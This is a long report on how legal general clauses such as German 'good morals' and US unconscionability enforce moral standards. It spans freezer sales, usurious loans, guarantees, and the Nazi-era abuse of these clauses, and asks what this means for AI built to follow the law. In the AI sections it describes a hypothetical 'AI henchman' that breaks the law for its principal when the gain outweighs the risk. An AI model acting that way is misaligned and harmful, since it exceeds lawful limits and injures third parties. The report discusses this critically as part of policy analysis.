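# Good morals, unconscionability and unfairness: how law enforces moral standards, and what this means for AI that follows the law

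## How law takes in moral standards, and why this matters for AI built to obey the law

Most legal systems have a few provisions that let courts or agencies undo or punish conduct for being immoral, unconscionable or unfair, without listing the acts that count. Lawyers call such a provision a general clause. The German Civil Code has had one against contracts that offend good morals since it took effect in 1900. American judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable bargain, and consumer agencies in several countries act against unfair trading. These clauses matter for a proposal in AI research to build AI systems that obey the law. How decently such a system would behave depends on how much of morality the law already takes in, and the law does this most openly through general clauses.

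*Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso*, a New York case from 1966, shows a moral standard at work in law. A company sold the Reynosos a refrigerator-freezer for $900 plus a credit charge of $245.88, or $1,145.88 in total. The appliance had cost the company $348. The written contract was in English, a foreign language to the buyers, and nobody translated or explained it to them. When the company sued, the buyers did not plead fraud, so the court could not decide the case on that ground. The judge recalled that people are normally free to make whatever contracts they please if there is no fraud or illegality.

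That left section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a statute on commercial dealings that American states have adopted in much the same form. It lets a court refuse to enforce a contract that it finds unconscionable, but does not specify a price or profit margin that makes a contract unconscionable. The trial judge relied on it to find the freezer contract unconscionable. In a ruling of a few lines in *Frostifresh Corp. v. Reynoso*, the appeal court agreed, but held that the company should still recover its net cost and a reasonable profit, along with necessary trucking and service charges and reasonable finance charges. A rule against fraud might have been enough if the buyers had invoked it, but they did not, so the court had nothing more specific to apply.

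### Rules, standards and general clauses

Section 2-302 differs from a speed limit mostly in when its content is decided. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow drew the distinction that most later writers use, between rules, which are norms given content before people act, and standards, which are given content afterwards. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, which the driver can read off a sign. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides after the crash what speed was reasonable on that road in that weather.

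Whether a law is a rule or a standard doesn't depend on its length or complexity. A tax schedule of four hundred lines is still a rule, and "act fairly" is a standard. A legislature should choose between them largely by what each takes to write, learn and apply, which is how Kaplow (2012) compares them in *General Characteristics of Rules*. Laws also change from one type towards the other. A standard becomes more like a rule as court judgments accumulate, and a rule becomes more like a standard when courts add exceptions that nobody could have foreseen.

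A general clause is the broadest kind of legal standard. Section 138(1) of the German Civil Code, for example, voids any legal transaction that offends good morals, but does not define good morals. It covers leases, loans, wills and company agreements, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed covers only driving. Other European codes use a similar phrase, *public policy*. *Interpretation of the General Clauses 'Public Policy' and 'Good Morals'*, an article on European contract law, describes both as open norms, which a court has to interpret before it can apply them. Legal scholars disagree about what judges are doing when they interpret these norms. According to the Blackwell's synopsis of her book, the German scholar Marietta Auer argues that the usual methods of legal reasoning cannot fully explain this interpretation, and that one must also consider how the ethics behind private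 law shifted during the twentieth century.

This openness reduces legal determinacy, the degree to which a person can tell in advance how the law will judge an act. Section 2-302 is less determinate than a speed limit, as two 1969 New York cases involving the finance company Star Credit show. In *Jones v. Star Credit*, two welfare recipients had agreed to pay $900 for a home freezer, or $1,234.80 with credit charges, insurance and sales tax. The freezer had a maximum retail value of about $300, and the New York Supreme Court held the contract unconscionable. In the other case, a different New York court let the company's price for a home freezer stand. According to *Toker v. Westerman*, a later judgment that compares several of these sales, it did so because nobody had offered evidence of the freezer's true market price.

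So a seller in 1969 could have guessed that charging three times the market value was legally risky. No one could reliably predict whether charging twice the value was, and the outcome depended partly on what the buyer could prove. But a seller who charged close to the market price was safe, so the clause did give sellers guidance. Standards can be more or less determinate, and even a vague one can be quite predictable at the extremes.

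### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the proposal to build law-abiding AI. It is about AI agents, defined as systems that can do any task a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. The question is what the agent should do when its principal orders something illegal, or gives it a lawful goal that is easier to reach by breaking the law.

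A law-following AI refuses in both cases. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal to its principal but treats legal penalties as just another risk to weigh. A competent henchman avoids wrongs that victims could easily detect and trace, because these would land its principal in court, but it breaks the law when the principal stands to gain and the risk looks worth taking. Training an AI to do whatever its user intends would produce a henchman if the user is unscrupulous.

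The law at present imposes duties on humans and their organisations, so an AI agent that empties a bank account does not itself commit theft. The working test is therefore whether the act would be illegal if a human did it. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and have the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them any rights. Earlier writers tended to imagine programmers translating statutes into code. Language models can already read statutes and judgments as they stand, so O'Keefe and colleagues instead want AI agents to have a general disposition to obey the law, including laws that change after training.

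The proposal gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and leaves open how much other law an AI agent should have to follow. It allows that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk. It makes its most confident case for AI agents that do government work, where immunities make it hard to sue anyone afterwards. Contract and consumer law, which contain most of the moral general clauses, are not among its priorities. A study of these clauses can help decide whether contract and consumer law should be included.

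Developers can also give an AI moral constraints directly, an approach known as value alignment, but its weak point is that the developers choose the constraints. In early 2024, when Google's image generator Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, critics took it as proof that a few company employees were imposing their politics on everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to bind people who disagree, because elected legislatures make much of it and courts can settle disputes about what it means. They add that legal rules tend to be much clearer than ethical maxims.

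That last argument is the weakest when applied to general clauses. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, repeat that legal prohibitions are more precise than moral ones, and also observe that standards of reasonableness are pervasive in the law. Both statements are true, but the second limits the first, because legal precision is found mainly in rules. An AI that has to work out whether a price is unconscionable gets some help from past cases, but then faces much the same question as a moral philosopher would.

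The legal scholar Jack Boeglin (2026) writes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that lawyers agree about legality far more than people agree about ethics. He points out that American appeal courts affirm over 90 percent of the federal trial court decisions that come before them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because appeal courts often defer to the trial judge and can affirm a decision they would not have reached themselves. The figure also covers all kinds of disputes, not just those about moral standards. Boeglin's better point is that a court has to answer the question in front of it, even if only after the event, while ethicists can go on arguing indefinitely.

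### The harm that law permits

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call reliable obedience to the law a lower bound for safe and ethical behaviour by AI, necessary but not sufficient. Their survey also looks at how AI systems could borrow judges' methods of interpretation, or the duties that trustees and other agents owe to the people they serve. But they are plain that the content of the law leaves many important moral questions open and encodes only a small part of what a community values. Some of these gaps are deliberate. Free speech protections, for instance, stop legislatures from banning much speech that most people would think wrong.

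Obeying the law is not strictly necessary for decent behaviour either. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they accept that smaller breaches can be justified, such as speeding in a medical emergency. The claim that law sets a lower bound is best read as applying to ordinary law in a tolerably just state. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, and the interesting question is how far decent behaviour goes beyond what the law requires.

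This report uses "lawful-harm gap" to mean the set of acts that are morally wrong and harmful but that the law permits. In one of Boeglin's examples, a social media algorithm selects posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention, which can mean showing a teenager with body-image problems a stream of posts that glorify thinness. This may fall in the gap, because the law may well allow it if the system owes the teenager no special duty of care or loyalty. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because people disagree about which lawful acts are wrong, but they agree about enough of them to compare legal systems.

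Boeglin is not very worried that the law is incomplete. He thinks this would be a strong objection if AI systems acted on their own account, but that for the foreseeable future nearly all of them will act for somebody. Where the law gives no answer, the AI could look for the moral principles behind the law, fall back on an ethical theory, or leave the choice to the person it works for. The last option is the simplest, but it fails in exactly the cases that matter here, such as the sale to the Reynosos, where it would have left the choice to the seller.

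The hypothesis to test is that a legal system with moral general clauses leaves a smaller lawful-harm gap than one without them, because obeying it already requires moral judgment. An AI that follows only specific rules can sell the freezer at $1,145.88 and still be law-abiding. One that must also respect a ban on unconscionable dealing has to ask whether the price takes advantage of the buyer. The literature on law-following AI offers some support for this hypothesis. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that their agents will at least need descriptive ethical reasoning to understand what the law is. Boeglin also rejects the view that developers can leave ethics out and simply minimise liability, arguing that legal reasoning itself draws on norms from outside the law.

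The word *descriptive* in that footnote matters because an AI can predict what a judge will find immoral without holding any moral view, much as an atheist can know what a church forbids. This may not affect the size of the gap, as long as the prediction is right and the judge's morality is sound. But it matters a lot if the judge's morality is bad, or if the AI cannot tell what the judge will do (how it should act then is a separate dispute). The hypothesis could also fail because courts might use their general clauses so rarely that the clauses have almost no effect.

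### Four questions for any general clause

Whether a clause narrows the gap depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What is the test?
2. Whose moral view fills it?
3. What has it caught that specific rules missed?
4. What happens to the person who fails it?

The wording of the test matters because the legal test for words like *unfair* differs from place to place. It may depend on the motives of the person who acted under one law, on the harm to consumers under another, and on what a well-informed buyer would have understood under a third. An AI trained on one of these tests would make mistakes under the others.

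Under the usual doctrine, judges applying a moral test may not simply follow their own sense of what is right. The Dutch civil code even specifies what a court should take into account when it decides what good faith requires. But someone still has to decide what the community's morality is, and a clause can be no better than the morality that courts read into it.

Court decisions that apply a general moral standard, such as good morals or unconscionability, are the best evidence of how far these standards narrow the gap between law and morality. A decision counts only if the claim would have failed without the standard. If the judges also cited a specific rule that would have been enough, the standard has not narrowed the gap.

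The consequences of failing the test matter more for an AI than for a human seller. Much of private law removes the legal effect of an act without punishing anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues see promise in this for AI, because the law could release a person from a bad contract that an AI henchman lured them into. But making a contract that a court later refuses to enforce does not necessarily breach any duty. The company that sold the Reynosos their freezer lost its excess profit but was free to try the same terms on the next customer. An AI agent that refuses only illegal acts could have drafted that contract.

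## German contract law: bargains void for offending good morals

A German court would assess the sale of a freezer for three times its retail value, as in *Jones v. Star Credit*, under section 138 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB). Subsection 1 is the general clause on good morals, and subsection 2 adds usury as a particular example. Subsection 2 applies when one person exploits another's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgment or considerable weakness of will, and so obtains a benefit clearly out of proportion to what they give in return. Usury in this sense covers sales and leases as well as loans.

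The usury provision grew out of criminal law. Imperial statutes of 1880 and 1893 punished usurers and invalidated their contracts, and the BGB set out the civil rule separately in 1900. Usury is still a crime. Subsection 1 is much broader, and judges apply it by asking what offends the sense of decency of all fair and right-thinking people, a test with a long and partly shameful history.

German courts apply the good morals test to the whole character of the deal, including its content, its purpose and the parties' motives. The Munich appeal court (OLG München) summed up the case law in *Sittenwidrigkeit von „sale and rent back“-Verträgen über Kraftfahrzeuge* (2026), a judgment on cars that owners sell and then rent back. A person can fail the test without realising that the deal is immoral or intending any harm. It is enough that they know the facts that make it immoral, or are grossly negligent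 in ignoring them.

### The usury-like transaction

A victim who relies on subsection 2 has to prove both the disproportion and the exploitation. An expert can establish the disproportion by valuing the goods. Exploitation is much harder to prove, because it depends on what the other party knew about the victim's situation and how they used it. Courts have therefore developed a third category under subsection 1, the usury-like transaction, which covers lopsided deals where the victim cannot prove exploitation.

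A court first compares the objective values of what each side promised on the day of the contract, usually by looking at market prices. A clear disproportion does not make the contract void by itself. At least one further circumstance must make the deal as a whole immoral, usually a reprehensible attitude in the party who gains. If the disproportion is especially gross, the court can infer this attitude from it. For land, the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, treats the disproportion as especially gross when one side's performance is worth at least 90 percent more than the other's.

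The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil V ZR 155/24* (2025) shows how much this helps a claimant. A woman who was separating from her husband sold four tenths of a plot of land in 2019. In return, the two buyers only promised to relieve her of her share of a bank loan, about €54,800. She valued what she had sold at €276,000, roughly five times as much. The regional court called her valuation implausible because her husband owned half the plot and lived there alone, so a buyer might pay less for the rest. The Berlin appeal court also rejected her claim, without deciding how far apart the values were.

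The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to a different panel of appeal judges. It held that she could take four tenths of the value of the whole plot, without guessing at a discount. If the gap is nearly as large as she says, the judges must presume that the buyers had a reprehensible attitude, and then weigh this presumption with the other evidence. The outcome may therefore depend mostly on a surveyor's report.

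### The interest rate that makes a loan void

Courts came closest to fixed numbers with consumer loans. In an early case, OLG Celle (1979), the court voided an instalment bank's loan because its terms were clearly out of proportion and the bank had knowingly exploited its borrowers' weaker position. The Bundesgerichtshof held that a lender also exploits a borrower if it recklessly ignores the fact that the borrower agrees to harsh terms only out of weakness. According to *Kredit und Restschuldversicherung* (2015), published by Infodienst Schuldnerberatung, an information service for debt advisers, the court then settled on treating the disproportion as normally clear if the contract rate exceeds the market rate by 100 percent, or by 12 percentage points.

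If the market rate is 5 percent, the presumption starts at 10 percent. The 12-point limit matters only when the market rate is above 12 percent. At a market rate of 15 percent, for example, it lowers the threshold from 30 percent to 27.

This test has been in the code itself since 20 November 2026, as section 492(9). The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which implements an EU directive on consumer credit, added it. A consumer loan is now void if its effective annual rate is clearly out of proportion to the market rate for comparable loans, which as a rule means 100 percent or 12 percentage points above the market rate. Any security that the borrower gave for the loan is void too. The biggest change is that a court no longer has to find or presume that the lender exploited anyone, because the new provision does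 not mention the lender's state of mind.

Section 138 still matters for loans that the new provision doesn't cover, such as mortgages and business loans. The Hamburg institute for financial services iff points out in *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026) that pawn loans also remain outside the special rules on consumer credit, despite their considerable risks. For payment cards with a credit function, Omlor (2026) argues that whether the old or new law applies depends on when the parties made the underlying contract.

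### A daughter's guarantee

The best-known case on section 138 concerned a guarantee. A guarantor promises to pay someone else's debt and normally gets nothing in return, so a court could not use interest rates or market prices to compare what each side gave. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's final judgment, an estate agent asked a savings bank in November 1982 to raise his credit limit from DM 50,000 to DM 100,000, and the bank first wanted a guarantee from his daughter. She was 21, had recently started work in a fish factory for about DM 1,150 a month after tax, and owned nothing. A bank employee told her that she was not taking on any important obligation and that he needed her signature for his files.

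She became liable for up to DM 100,000, more than seven years of her net pay, plus interest. The standard form also covered all her father's other debts to the bank up to that limit, including a building loan of about DM 2.5 million that nobody mentioned to her. Her father later went into shipping and got into difficulties, and the bank demanded the money from her. A regional court found for the bank, and an appeal court found for the daughter. In 1989 the Bundesgerichtshof found for the bank, in line with its view that adults are free to take on risky obligations.

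On 19 October 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht 1993) quashed that judgment. It reasoned from freedom of contract, which the German constitution protects as part of each person's freedom to run their own life. Both parties have this freedom, but one cannot use it if the other can dictate the terms. A contract also depends on the state to enforce it, so it is not purely private. Civil courts must therefore review a contract that burdens one side unusually heavily and resulted from structurally unequal bargaining, and general clauses such as section 138 let them do so.

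The Constitutional Court was also responding to a common practice. According to Becker's commentary on the ruling, it observed that banks had come to take guarantees from relatives without checking whether the relatives could pay. But it did not declare such guarantees void in general, and it left the Bundesgerichtshof to decide this case.

The Bundesgerichtshof now held the guarantee void under section 138(1). It still required more than a heavy burden, even if the guarantor has no means of paying: there must be further circumstances for which the creditor is responsible. The court found two. The father had put pressure on his inexperienced daughter, against the duty of consideration that parents and children owe each other under the BGB, and the bank must have noticed this or had chosen not to see it. The bank's employee had also made the guarantee sound like a formality. The court left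 open whether the father's conduct would have been enough without the employee's remark.

The case is good but imperfect evidence that a moral clause can catch what other law misses. The appeal court had already freed the daughter on a more specific ground, a claim for damages over the bank's misleading remark during the negotiations. The Bundesgerichtshof could have accepted that in 1989 without relying on good morals. But section 138 also protects a child whose bank says nothing misleading but asks for a guarantee that it knows the child can never pay. Later case law turned this protection into another presumption. If a close relative could not cover even the running interest from the income that creditors can seize, courts presume that the relative signed out of emotional attachment and that the bank exploited this.

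### Selling a car and renting it back

Lawyers sort the decisions under section 138 into groups. Besides usury-like deals and relatives' guarantees, the main groups are contracts that take away a person's economic freedom, collateral worth far more than the debt it covers, and agreements that cheat third parties such as other creditors. A new scheme may not fit neatly into any group, as in the Munich case from February 2026.

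In June 2024 a woman sold her old Mercedes to a company for €3,000 and kept driving it under an 84-day lease from an associated company, at €480 a month. At the end of the lease the car was to be auctioned, with a minimum bid equal to the €3,000 plus any unpaid charges. She could bid, and any surplus would go to her. The company advertised the arrangement as quick money for people with bad credit records.

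The judges estimated the car's trade value at €6,072 and took off 10 percent because it needed repairs. That left it worth about 82 percent more than the company had paid, short of the 90 percent line. The OLG München voided the deal anyway, because it looked at the sale and the lease together. In economic terms, the woman had borrowed €3,000 against her car, and the rent amounted to interest of 16 percent a month. Getting the car back would have cost her €4,538.76 in all.

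The small print also counted against the company. It could end the lease if a payment was five days late, it did not have to tell the customer when or where the auction would take place, and it paid out the surplus only on request. The right to bid was worth little to someone who had made the deal because they lacked cash. The judges concluded that the company had set out to exploit the woman's financial distress.

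The Bundesgerichtshof had ruled against an earlier version of these contracts in 2022, and the company then rewrote its auction terms. Such a rewrite would easily have evaded a rule that listed forbidden terms. But the openness of section 138 also made the outcome less certain. The lower court in Munich had upheld the new contracts, following judgments from regional courts in Berlin, Cologne and Frankfurt, and the case has since gone to the Bundesgerichtshof. The company describes the model as a mass business, so many customers do not yet know whether they still own their cars.

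### What each side gets back

Neither side can demand performance of a void contract, and each must in principle return what it has received. German courts do not usually replace an immoral price with a fair one. A lender who charges a usurious rate loses all the interest, including the part that would have been lawful. In *Frostifresh*, by contrast, the American court let the seller recover its costs and a reasonable profit.

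Property is more complicated, because German law treats the sale of a thing and the transfer of ownership as separate transactions. In its 2025 land case the Bundesgerichtshof explained that when a deal is usury-like under subsection 1, normally only the sale is void. The buyers become owners, and the seller has to claim the land back from them. Under the usury provision in subsection 2, the victim's transfer is void as well, so she remains the owner and only needs the land register corrected. The Munich court relied on subsection 1 but treated the transfer of the car as void too, because in its view the immorality also affected the transfer.

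The second sentence of section 817 of the BGB stops people who acted immorally from reclaiming what they handed over. Taken literally, this would let the borrower keep the whole of a usurious loan. Traditionally, though, the lender is treated as having handed over only the use of the money for a time. The lender can't charge for that use or demand the capital early, but the borrower must repay the capital on the agreed dates.

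Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg (2025), a consumer organisation, took this approach in a dispute over an instalment loan and four refinancings, and asked for the loans to be recalculated without interest or costs. The bank paid before the court in Mainz could rule. The regional court in Erfurt was harsher on a lender that had charged 18.4 percent interest, and ruled that the borrower did not have to repay even the capital, according to a law firm's summary, *LG Erfurt* (2023). Section 492(9) contains no rule on this point, so it can still be disputed under the new law.

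Courts also disagree about whether the car company can recover the purchase price it paid its customers. Appeal courts in Frankfurt, Düsseldorf and Jena refused to allow this. The Munich judges allowed it because they found the immorality in failing to pay the woman about €2,400 more, not in paying her €3,000. They also thought that section 817 should not serve as a punishment. This reading of the law is tidier, but it makes the scheme much less risky for the company. If customers who sue merely return the price and keep the car, the company can still profit from customers who never sue. Section 138 also does not provide for damages, so a victim seeking them needs another basis, such as section 826, which covers intentional harm contrary to good morals.

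### How far numbers have replaced moral judgment

One could argue from this evidence that section 138 is no longer much of a moral clause. Kaplow's point that standards become rules as judgments accumulate describes consumer loans well. Courts can now compare two interest rates, whereas in 1979 they still had to show that a bank had knowingly exploited its customers. Universität des Saarlandes' *Fall 4*, a model answer for law students, presents the two thresholds as a rule of thumb.

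The numbers seem to have made the German clause more useful. Austria's civil code also has a general clause on good morals, and the Austrian government's draft for the same EU directive relied on it instead of setting a ceiling. In May 2026, a speaker in the Austrian parliament objected that the consumer ministry could find only one supreme court ruling that had treated an interest rate as usurious, a roughly 70-year-old decision about a rate of 36 percent. A politician's speech is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that a clause without figures can go almost unused.

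Even for loans, the thresholds are not strict rules. In a 1983 ruling, available from the legal publisher Haufe, a rate just under 100 percent above the market rate was enough to void a loan when combined with unclear and harsh terms. Courts also have to decide which costs to include in the comparison. The parties in that case disputed broker's fees, and those in a 2011 case, also published by Haufe, disputed the cost of payment protection insurance. The new statute keeps the words "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions in both directions.

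The near-rule view is much weaker outside consumer credit. A court may presume a reprehensible attitude once the 90 percent line is crossed, but the car company stayed below that line and still lost. No threshold existed for guarantees when the daughter's case came up, and the courts created one only after deciding that such guarantees were wrong. The figures are better understood as the settled part of a moral standard that remains open elsewhere. A business can expect to lose if it crosses them and may still lose if it stays just below them.

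The good morals rule does not prevent every harmful bargain. If a bank charges a poor borrower 9.5 percent when the market rate is 5 percent, courts do not presume that the loan offends good morals, and the borrower will probably have to pay if the other terms are fair.

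## Whose morality German judges applied, from 1901 through the Nazi period to today

German courts now have figures for judging loans and land deals, but for most other deals a judge still has to decide what good morals require. Anstötz (2023), in *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung*, quotes the reasons that the drafters of the Civil Code published in 1888. The drafters conceded that judges had never had so much discretion in large areas of law and that mistakes were possible, but they trusted German judges to be conscientious.

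### The sense of decency of all who think fairly and justly

On 11 April 1901 the Imperial Court (Reichsgericht), Germany's highest civil court until 1945, held that an act offends good morals if it offends the sense of decency of all who think fairly and justly. German judges still use this test. The court did not want a judge's private feelings to decide the case, so it referred judges to a moral standard outside both the statute and themselves.

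It is less clear where a judge should look for that morality. An opinion poll could settle many cases if the formula refers to what people actually believe, but it proves little if the formula refers to what decent people would believe, because the majority may be wrong. A sceptic would say that judges apply their own views and attribute them to decent people.

Commentaries from before 1933 told judges to follow the people's prevailing moral feeling but to ignore especially lax views. One counted wartime and postwar attitudes as lax. So a judge could start from public opinion and leave out the part he disapproved of.

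Critics call the formula empty because a judge must already know what is fair to pick out the people who think fairly, and the formula doesn't define fairness. Anstötz concludes that this choice depended largely on the judge's own moral ideas, and that expressions such as "good morals" and "good faith" have no real content of their own. Courts still kept the formula, and Haberstumpf's book *Die Formel vom Anstandsgefühl aller billig und gerecht Denkenden in der Rechtsprechung* (1976) examines how the post-war Bundesgerichtshof used it in its reasoning.

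The critics are right about the content, but the formula has some effect on how judges argue. A judge who has to appeal to shared morality cannot void a contract just because he finds it distasteful, and if he misjudges which moral views people share, other lawyers can object, as long as they are free to do so.

### The same words after 1933

The National Socialists left most of the Civil Code unchanged outside its books on family and inheritance law. They could not write a new code quickly, so they needed judges to adapt the old one. Tauchen adds that they wanted to appear to act legally. In 1933 the jurist Carl Schmitt published guidelines for legal practice that required National Socialist principles to determine the meaning of good morals and good faith. In 1936 Hans Frank, who led the regime's lawyers, told them to ask themselves how the Führer would decide in their place.

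This gave the formula a very specific meaning. Judges were now supposed to follow "healthy popular feeling", and Hitler claimed the authority to say what the people felt.

The Imperial Court adopted this view on 13 March 1936. It ruled that good morals took their content from the popular feeling that had prevailed since 1933, which it equated with the National Socialist worldview. In a passage that Anstötz quotes, the court demanded that selfishness harmful to the community be fought in civil as well as criminal law.

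The case was about lopsided contracts and had nothing to do with race. The doctrine of the usury-like transaction, under which victims don't have to prove exploitation, goes back to this ruling. Post-war courts continued to apply the doctrine without the Nazi ideology.

In other cases courts used section 138 itself to discriminate. In July 1933 a man named Günther adopted a man named Manasse, a baptised Protestant and war veteran of Jewish descent, so that Manasse could have a German-sounding name. Although no statute yet prohibited such an adoption, the regional court in Berlin held the contract void for offending good morals, because it disguised Manasse's origins and the new state wanted to separate "Aryans" from others.

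The Hamburg appeal court did much the same in November 1935. A Jewish merchant had bought a coffee mail-order business along with its "Aryan" trade name, and the seller had promised not to compete with him. When the buyer sued to enforce that promise, the seller argued that the contracts were void. The judges admitted that no specific provision dealt with the question, but they held the agreement on the name immoral because customers who avoided Jewish shops would not know who owned this one.

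Anstötz objects that the Hamburg judges never mentioned the commercial code's existing rule against misleading business names. In 1934 the Kammergericht in Berlin had relied mainly on that rule, with good morals only as an extra argument, when it stopped a Jewish-owned leather firm from using the word "German" in a new name. A court that already knew what result it wanted could use the specific rule just as easily as good morals.

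### Dismissals, tenancies and a film director

Courts often decided employment cases under terms nearly as open-ended as good morals. Grunsky's *Gesetzesauslegung durch die Zivilgerichte im Dritten Reich* lists a ruling in which the Reich Labour Court relied on good faith to let an employer dismiss a Jewish apprentice, although apprentices had stronger protection than other workers. In another, the court accepted that an employer had an "important reason" to dismiss a man because his wife shopped at a Jewish department store.

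A Leipzig labour court used the same words in 1940 against a department head who had said she would never become a National Socialist. Her employer got on well with her and had apparently acted under pressure from party offices. The judges said this did not matter, and asked only whether the firm could answer to the people as a whole for keeping her. They added that it would make no difference even if 99 percent of the workforce were hostile to the state.

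Statutes with more specific wording gave Jewish workers little more protection. One required employers to pay workers for 1 May, and another extended this to Hitler's fiftieth birthday in 1939. Neither excluded Jews, but the regional labour court in Koblenz used the statutes' purpose to create an exception. It refused a Jewish worker his pay for both days, reasoning that the holidays were meant for people who could share in the celebrations.

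Landlords who wanted to evict Jewish tenants relied on section 2 of the Tenant Protection Act, which let them end a lease if the tenant caused a substantial nuisance. In September 1938 the local court in Berlin-Schöneberg decided that a Jewish tenant was a nuisance just by living there. According to the extract that Universität Frankfurt reprints, the court did not care whether the nuisance came from what the tenant did or failed to do, or from who the tenant was.

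The provision also required fault. Lecture notes from Universität Trier record that the court conceded the tenant was not really to blame, but treated the lack of a proper "inner attitude" to living with Germans as fault. In December 1938 the regional court in Koblenz ordered two elderly Jewish women out of their flat, and Mahnmal Koblenz (2018), a local memorial project, reports that the great majority of lawyers went along with such arguments. The courts had already begun to abolish the protection of Jewish tenants before a statute largely did so in 1939. They relied on interpreting the ordinary words "nuisance" and "fault", without appealing to good morals.

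The best-known case of the period also did not depend on a general clause. Krach (2005), in *Herzfelder ./. Schweitzer Verlag, OLG München 5 U 791/37*, describes how the film company Ufa agreed in February 1933 to pay 130,000 Reichsmarks for the rights to a work by the director Eric Charell. Ufa knew Charell was Jewish. It paid a first instalment of 26,000 Reichsmarks. The contract let Ufa withdraw if Charell could not direct the film because of illness, death or a similar reason.

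Ufa's board soon changed its mind and decided to cancel the contract immediately "under the prevailing circumstances", according to its minutes, published as *On the Continued Employment of Jewish Staff Members and Employees*. Ufa withdrew on 5 April and sued for its money. Charell was able to direct, but the Imperial Court held in June 1936 that his descent was a "similar reason". In the court's view, only people of German descent now had full legal standing, so a loss of standing on racial grounds could be treated like illness or death.

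The judges reached this result by applying the ordinary rules for interpreting contracts. One of these, section 157 of the Civil Code, mentions good faith, but nobody claimed that the contract was immoral.

A Munich court had already used a similar interpretation to help a Jewish author. Felix Herzfelder had written on inheritance law for a leading commentary on the Civil Code since 1898, and his publisher dropped him in December 1933. His contract guaranteed him at least half his previous fee if a lasting illness kept him from finishing the next edition. In 1935 the appeal court accepted that the publisher no longer had to print a Jewish author, but it treated his exclusion like a lasting illness and confirmed his right to 7,000 Reichsmarks. It ruled for him again in 1937, although the publisher had submitted a legal opinion from the Nazi party. Krach suggests that the judges may have decided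 on the result first and then found reasoning to support it.

Grunsky gives some idea of how common such choices were. He went through a year's issues of the period's largest legal journal, from mid-1939 to mid-1940, and found 38 civil judgments in which the courts either advanced Nazi ideology when the wording of the law didn't force them to, or tried to fend it off. In 21 they did the first, in 14 the second, and in 3 both. He concluded that good and bad were fairly evenly spread, which is generous. Even a judgment he praises secured an architect his fee partly because the racial laws treated a man with one Jewish grandparent much like other Germans.

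The sample includes only published judgments. Grunsky thinks the unpublished ones were probably better, since editors preferred loyal decisions and judges had reason to hide the rest. His list also shows that the regime relied little on general clauses by then. Most of the 21 judgments concern fairly specific provisions on land, mortgages, marriage or court procedure, and only a few depend on good faith or an "important reason".

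### Did open clauses or strict obedience do more harm?

The law professor Justus Wilhelm Hedemann had warned of the danger in 1933, in *Die Flucht in die Generalklauseln* ("The Flight into General Clauses"). He thought judges reached for vague clauses too readily, and that this made the law soft, uncertain and arbitrary. Judges had been doing this since before the Nazis came to power. After the hyperinflation of 1923, for example, the Imperial Court used good faith to let creditors claim more than the worthless face value of old mortgages. But Hedemann then found nothing wrong with how the National Socialists used the same clauses. Anstötz agrees with the legal historian Fritjof Börner that Hedemann's book was more of a useful tip to the new state than a warning.

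Bernd Rüthers's *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation"), first published in 1968, became the standard study of what followed. Rüthers showed how far courts and scholars had rebuilt private law by giving old provisions a new meaning. Nazi writers named many sources of law, including the people's spirit and the party programme, but never ranked them clearly, except that the Führer's will came first whenever he had made it plain.

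His findings are hard to reconcile with an explanation that many lawyers accepted after the war, that judges did wrong because they obeyed statutes too strictly. In 1946 the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch blamed legal positivism, by which he meant the belief that a statute binds judges whatever its content. According to Frassek (2010), the charge was that positivism had made lawyers blind to the regime's atrocities and "defenceless" against them.

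But in many private law cases, judges did not merely obey the statutes. JTA's *Jewish Cattle Dealers Lose Suit Against Reich Cooperative*, a news agency report from the time, describes a court in Aachen that rejected the "dead letter of the law" in favour of its meaning under Nazi racial principles. In August 1935 the regional court in Königsberg refused to let a Jewish man and a non-Jewish woman marry, although the statutes allowed such marriages until the Nuremberg laws banned them some weeks later.

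Reading the law strictly sometimes protected people. In 1939 the Reich Labour Court ordered a Nazi-affiliated civil servants' association to keep paying a pension to a Jehovah's Witness who had been imprisoned for his banned religious activity. The court treated the pension as an ordinary debt, which only legislation could cancel.

A decree of November 1938 cancelled the pensions of Jewish managers whom companies dismissed under it. One Jewish manager had already retired in May 1932, and his former employer wanted to stop paying him too. The Imperial Court refused to extend the decree to him. But his pension contract left the amount to "fair discretion", and the judges used those words to reduce it, reasoning that too generous a pension for a Jew would offend healthy popular feeling.

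Radbruch's explanation fits the regime's own legislation better. Nazi legal theory let judges disregard statutes from before 1933 that conflicted with the new worldview, but not later statutes. For example, a judge who faithfully applied the November decree took away people's pensions without having to interpret anything. Open clauses let judges start the persecution before the legislation was ready, and they then carried out the legislation by strictly obeying it.

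An AI agent that only predicted what judges would find immoral could have foreseen in 1935 that a court would void the sale of the coffee firm's name. If it had acted on that prediction, it would have helped push a Jewish merchant out of business.

### Constitutional values as the new content

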